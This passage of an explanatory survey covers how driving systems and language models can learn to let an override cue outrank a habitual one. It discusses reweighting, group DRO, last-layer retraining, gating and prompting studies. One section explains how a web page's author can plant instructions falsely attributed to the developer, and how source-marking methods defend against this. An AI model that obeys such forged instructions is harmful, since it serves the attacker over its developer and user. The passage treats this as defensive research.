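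Some pairs of versions in *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, also differed in more than the intended way. Its audit rejected all 142 pairs of two types for this reason. It passed all 53 pairs of a third type and 30 of 32 of a fourth, and the controlled comparisons use only pairs that passed.

Graders can introduce errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correct marks they already knew. When the grader was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded every answer accurately. When it was also given the hidden condition, such as the fact that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it accurately graded all 360 answers where the condition applied. But where the condition did not apply, it made the same error the test was meant to detect and marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong.

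Of the 120 answers to questions without the condition, 24 were wrong, a false-override rate of 20%, but the grader marked 119 wrong, which would raise the rate to 99%. Li and colleagues recommend reading the choice directly from the response or giving the grader separate instructions for each version. In the junction test, the tester can compare the car's recorded movements with the right action for that version, without asking a grader to interpret the scene.

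## Which kinds of training and design make overrides work?

Engineers can try to reduce missed overrides by changing the training data, the loss, one layer of the network, the way the system combines its cues, or only the prompt. Many of these remedies raise scores on cases where the habitual cue misleads. Far fewer studies test cases where no override is in force, and a remedy that merely makes a system more likely to override will lower scores on those cases.

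### More override cases, in matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to train the system on more cases, collected or staged, where an officer contradicts the traffic light. As in testing, these cases need matched versions without the override. Otherwise the system may learn a bad rule, such as doing the opposite of the light whenever someone gestures.

Suppose a simple system starts with no preference and trains on two scenes at a red light. In one, an officer waves it on. In the other, a pedestrian makes the same gesture in the same place. The right answers are opposite, so in the first training step the two scenes push the weights for their shared features, including the red light and the gesture, equally hard in opposite directions. These pushes cancel, and only the weight for the uniform changes. In later steps the pushes no longer cancel exactly, but the weight for the uniform still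 changes the most.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue, using scarce data and a very strong misleading correlation. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a program changes images just enough to flip the classifier's decision and adds the edited images to the training data. This supports training on small, targeted changes. However, the classifiers in that study could safely ignore the misleading cue, whereas a driving system still needs to use traffic lights.

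Override cases also have to stay in the training data until the end, or later training may undo the gain, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments with textures.

### Making each rare case count for more

If engineers cannot collect more overrides, they can give the existing ones more weight. Ordinary training follows the average gradient, which for overrides in 1 case in 1,000 is

0.999 × (gradient on ordinary cases) + 0.001 × (gradient on override cases)

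If one training case in 1,000 is an override, giving overrides and ordinary cases half the total weight each makes every override count 500 times as much as before and every ordinary case about half as much. One override then has as much influence as 999 ordinary cases.

In the two-weight system used to illustrate the loss arithmetic, the officer's weight took about 8,600 steps to overtake the light's. If ordinary cases and overrides count equally in the loss, the light is right in half of the weighted cases and wrong in the other half, so the initial push on its weight is zero, while the push on the officer's weight is 0.25. The system then obeys the officer after one step and gets both kinds of case right after two.

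Real training is less smooth because it uses small batches. With 100 cases per batch, about 90% of batches contain no override. When one appears, it counts about ten times as much as the other 99 cases combined. Drawing equal numbers from each group avoids these uneven updates but repeats the same few overrides many times.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its objective as

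minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on training cases from group g. For a system that always follows the light with 99.9% confidence, the ordinary average loss is only 0.0079. Group DRO instead uses the loss on the override group, which is 6.9.

This objective does little if the network can memorise the rare cases. Sagawa and colleagues' networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy on every group, so hardly any loss remained to reduce, but they still did badly on new examples from the rare groups. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers prevented memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table gives test accuracies on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour and gender is the misleading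 cue. The smallest groups made up about 1% of the training data.

| Data and training | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, group DRO | All cases, average loss | All cases, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
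| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

Under the ordinary loss, the penalty and early stopping worsened results for the worst-performing group, because a network that cannot fit every case fails first on the rare ones. Even with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With 100 overrides and 99,900 ordinary cases, this adds 0.1C to the loss for the overrides and about 0.003C to the loss for the ordinary cases.

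Giving override and ordinary cases equal total weight in training can sharply increase false overrides, because it trains the system as though overrides were in force half the time. Suppose a detector catches 95% of overrides and gives false alarms in 1% of ordinary cases. After an alarm, such a system would put the probability of an override at 99%. If overrides occur in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the true probability is 8.7%, and the system's log-odds for an override are too high by ln 999, or about 6.9.

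If the system estimates separately whether an override is in force, engineers can subtract the 6.9 units after training and then set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. They cannot do this cleanly if the system outputs only "stop" or "go". Group DRO guards against poor performance only in the groups that engineers define. They should therefore make a pedestrian waving at a red light its own group, or training may improve performance on other cases while worsening it on these.

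### What retraining the last layer reveals

A network's last layer typically computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally, froze the earlier layers, and fitted a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They call this method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

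If this repairs the errors, the network had already encoded the neglected cue but given it too little weight. On Waterbirds, a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly. Its worst-group accuracy was 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found limits to the method, using images with a digit stacked on a second picture, similar to those of Shah and colleagues. When the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a new classifier could recover its class even if the top digit had predicted that class perfectly in training. When the second picture was a car or truck, which are harder to distinguish, the classifier could do so reliably only if the digit sometimes failed to predict the class in training.

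When only the last layer is retrained, failure is harder to interpret than success. The network may not have encoded the override cue, or it may have encoded it in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. A new last layer can learn a veto, where the override cue outweighs the usual one, by giving the override cue a large weight. It can learn a reversal, where the override cue flips the meaning of the usual one, only if an earlier layer already combines the two cues. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on the Waterbirds dataset, a network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background. Retraining the last layer changes the weight given to each but does not let one cue control how the other is used.

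The method's effect was also modest on the texture–shape test. Training a new last layer on restyled photographs raised a standard network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. The new layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

Retraining a network's last layer on held-out data sometimes helps even when those data are unbalanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit came mainly from a better balance of groups. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the network's features behave differently on data it has not seen. The benefit disappeared when the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, so retraining the layer on more ordinary traffic would probably not help with overrides.

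### How these methods compare

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with published results for group DRO. Their table also includes MultiNLI, which tests whether two sentences contradict each other, and CivilComments, a task of identifying toxic comments. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Data | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
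| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Neither method is clearly better, and both make the system worse at ordinary cases. DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.9. If both changes carried over to a system where 1 case in 1,000 was an override, it would make more than 200 extra errors for every missed override it avoided. That might be acceptable if the extra errors were brief, unnecessary stops, but not if they meant driving through red lights.

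A table in *SAGE* (2026) gives much the same ranking, with 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for group DRO on the worst Waterbirds group. The DFR figures for the worst groups on Waterbirds and CelebA match the 2022 figures, including the margins of error, so they are probably not new measurements.

*SAGE* also shows how much these methods depend on knowing which cases are rare. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels during training because it trains a first model and then gives extra weight to the cases that model got wrong. On CelebA, it scored 81.1% on the worst group when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also uses group labels to choose the final version of every model it compares, including those trained without them.

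Group labels are less of an obstacle for staged overrides, since the person staging them knows which group each case belongs to. But engineers also need enough separate overrides to tune the system. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models became unreliable when the validation data contained few rare cases. With only ten overrides, one additional error lowers the measured accuracy on them by ten percentage points.

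*BiasFlow* (2026) cautions that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network's earlier layers have stopped encoding the misleading cue. This is a concern for waterbirds but not for traffic lights, where the network should keep encoding the light even when an override means it should not act on it.

### Building in a gate

The hidden-state formula from the theory of cue combination can also serve as a design. One part of the system estimates the probability g that an override is in force, a second reads the command, and a third handles ordinary driving, where the light applies. The system weights the second part's output by g and the third's by 1 − g. Engineers can adjust g for how common overrides are and give the first part a memory, so that g stays high while a bus hides the officer.

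A separate gate also makes better use of the training data. When a system is trained only on the correct action, a scene where an officer agrees with the light contributes about a thousandth as much to training as one where the officer contradicts it. If engineers instead label whether an officer is in charge, both kinds of scene are equally informative. Engineers can then train the gate on ordinary video of police directing traffic, even if it contains few conflicts.

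Rare data is still a problem with the gate, though. If the gate learns only from the final action, it may stay nearly closed, because the light alone predicts the action in 99.9% of cases. It may also learn to open for patrol cars instead of officers.

Recognition errors can be more dangerous with a gate than when the system weighs the cues against each other. Suppose the system mistakes a cyclist in a high-visibility jacket for an officer, sets g to 0.9 and reads a wave as "go" with 90% confidence. The probability of going at a red light is then about 81%. If the system had weighed a wave worth 3 units against a light worth 4.6, it would have waited. Designers who use a gate have to test it on people who resemble officers. A reversal needs a further change so that the part that handles the override still receives the habitual cue.

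### Writing the priorities down

Engineers can instead write explicit priority rules around a learned system. Traffic law already provides most of the priority order. A rule takes effect immediately, needs no training examples of overrides, and lets an inspector check what the car should do. Waymo's first fix for the school-bus errors changed the priority order in this way.

A rule can act only on what the system recognises, so it would not have helped the cars in Phoenix that failed to recognise the ramp closures. School-bus incidents also continued after Waymo's fix, so correcting one ranking may not be enough.

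Strict rankings also fail when obeying the top rule is more dangerous than breaking it. A car may have to enter a closed lane to avoid a lorry, and it must not hit a child because an officer waved it forward. Engineers can add exceptions, but each one can be triggered by mistake, as happened at the school buses. A workable compromise is to fix the ranking of authorities in rules and use learned components to estimate who is present, what they are ordering and whether the way is clear. This prevents training from gradually putting the traffic light back above the officer, but the car will still give full authority to an officer it has detected by mistake.

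### Teaching language models whom to obey

A language model may receive instructions from a developer's system prompt, a user's message and a web page it has opened. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user, who outranks text returned by tools. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports their finding that models without explicit training treated all these sources alike. To correct this, Wallace and colleagues trained models on both conflicting and compatible instructions, an approach similar to using matched pairs, so that a model learned to ignore a lower-ranked instruction only when it conflicted with a higher-ranked one.

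Geng and colleagues tested six models in 2025 on conflicting instructions about formatting. GPT-4o followed the higher-priority instruction 63.8% of the time, even when the prompt emphasised the ranking. Appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the system or the user. On another 2025 benchmark, IHEval, the best open model resolved 48% of conflicts correctly. These results show that declaring a ranking was not enough to make the models follow it reliably. Far stronger models have since replaced them, so the figures don't show how often current models fail.

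One weakness is that a model receives the ranking and the instructions as the same kind of text, so the author of a web page can write instructions and attribute them to the developer. Instructional Segment Embedding, a 2025 method, marks the source of each piece of text in the model's internal representation. The web page's author cannot change this marker by rewording the page, provided that the surrounding software assigns it correctly. The method requires a change to the model itself, so developers cannot add it through a prompt.

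Ranking sources can also make a model ignore useful information from low-ranked ones. If a user asks a model to plan a trip and a web page reports that a museum on the itinerary is closed, the model should change the plan, even though it shouldn't take orders from the page. A model that ignored all lower-ranked text would resist forged instructions but miss the closure. Tests of instruction hierarchies therefore need to include harmless instructions and useful facts from low-ranked sources as well as attacks.

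### Amplifying the supplied text

Sometimes the habitual cue is a fact that the model has memorised, and the override cue is a document that contradicts it. *Context-aware decoding*, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the model once with the document and once without it. For each possible next word y, it computes

score(y) = (1 + α) × s(y, with the document) − α × s(y, without the document)

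where s is the model's raw score for the word and α sets the strength of the correction. The model then converts these scores to probabilities as usual. At α = 0, nothing changes.

Suppose a model has memorised that a company's head is Smith, and a new document names Jones. The log-odds favour Smith by 4 without the document and by 1 with it, so the model still gives the old answer. At α = 1, the method doubles the log-odds with the document and subtracts the log-odds without it. The result is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which gives Jones a probability of 88%. The method required no further training, and Shi and colleagues found it particularly effective when the supplied text contradicted a model's prior knowledge.

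The method gives the document more weight but does not act as a gate, because the model can still give a memorised answer that starts with a large enough advantage. The document shifted the log-odds by 3 units, and the correction multiplied that shift by 1 + α. If the memorised answer had started 10 units ahead, α would have had to exceed about 2.3 to overturn it.

The method also amplifies the influence of documents that are wrong. If the page naming Jones were a forgery that shifted the log-odds by the same 3 units, the corrected model would be just as likely to repeat the name. A full test would therefore need to include outdated, irrelevant or forged texts that the model should not follow, and not only texts that correctly contradict its memory. Engineers could raise α only for trusted sources, but then another part of the system would have to determine which sources to trust.

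### Do better prompts help?

In published results, the effect of prompting ranges from eliminating the error to no benefit. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, by Heejin Jo, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts. The model never recommended driving, the correct answer, when it had no system prompt or only the role of an expert adviser. When it also had to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right 85% of the time. When it was instead told where the user was and where the car was parked, it was right 30% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 95%, and adding further background raised it to 100%.

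Jo attributes the improvement to the step where the model states the task. With the four-step prompt, the model's stated task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about the person in the three wrong ones. This fits the idea that the model has to write out the unstated condition before it chooses.

In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the four-step prompt. When Jo put the same four steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a job-interview coaching product, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 trials each.

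Jo's explanation is that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate manual test, a response first recommended walking, then worked through the steps and concluded that the car had to be driven. The explanation is plausible, but the longer prompt also changed the model's role, the length of its answers and much else. Moving the four steps to a different place in the same prompt would be a better test. Neither study included a case where walking was right, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would also have scored 100%.

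Wu and colleagues tested three short prompts on SaliTrap, their benchmark of impossible requests. In one, they told the model to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible. In another, they required it to state explicitly whether the task was feasible, and in the third, they warned it of a possible hidden flaw.

| Prompt | GLM-5.1: correct | GLM-5.1: never mentions the flaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: correct | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: never mentions the flaw |
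|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the conditions | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a verdict first | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

The gains range from 17.8 to 31.4 points. With the verdict prompt, the models almost never carried out a task without raising the problem, but most responses were still incorrect. In many of the remaining errors, the model presumably pointed out the flaw but carried on, or noticed it late. The prompts seem to have helped the models recognize flaws more than they helped them give those flaws priority over the task.

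Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from prompting when they scored matched pairs. They tested three prompts on four models, for twelve comparisons specified in advance. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one comparison showed a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, and six of the twelve estimates were negative. A fourth prompt, outside the twelve comparisons, asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. The table shows selected results.

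| Prompt | Model | Change in hit rate | Change in false overrides | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the goal into steps | DeepSeek R1 | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| Break the goal into steps | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.054 | +0.002 | −0.056 |
| List necessary conditions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| List necessary conditions | GPT-5.4 | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 |
| Imagine the resource is missing | DeepSeek R1 | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |

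Only the first row shows a reliable improvement. The last row shows that a score on override cases alone can be misleading. DeepSeek R1's hit rate hardly changed, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because it began to apply conditions that were absent.

Scoring explains part of the disagreement with SaliTrap. Because every SaliTrap request is impossible, a prompt that made a model decline an extra 30% of all requests, possible or not, would raise its score by 30 points without raising its selectivity. The SaliTrap models also had more room to improve. Without the prompts, the two models were right in 13% and 26% of cases, whereas Li and colleagues' four models already chose the override's action in at least 87% of the cases where it applied.

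On HOB, Li and colleagues' broader benchmark, a prompt asking for necessary conditions made Llama 4 Scout less ready to override, even though its overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. Its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on cases with a hidden condition and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on cases with the condition removed.

A question also counted as correct in these scores only if all ten answers were right. If the answers were independent, raising the accuracy of each answer from 90% to 95% would lift the score from 35% to 60%. This scoring rule could have magnified GPT-5.4's gain on HOB, where its overall score rose by 9 points with the same prompt and both kinds of case improved. HOB's poorly matched pairs may also have contributed, as may its grader, which was given the hidden condition. Li and colleagues do not attribute the difference to any one of these causes.

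Whether a model writes its choice before or after its reasoning may also matter. On the matched pairs, Li and colleagues required the choice on the first line of the response, so any conditions or steps written below it came too late to affect it. Jo suspects something similar happened inside the long prompt. Only reasoning before the visible response could help, and DeepSeek R1, the one model with a reliable gain, is built to reason that way. Researchers could test whether the prompts would help more if the choice came last by running them on the same pairs with the choice on the last line.
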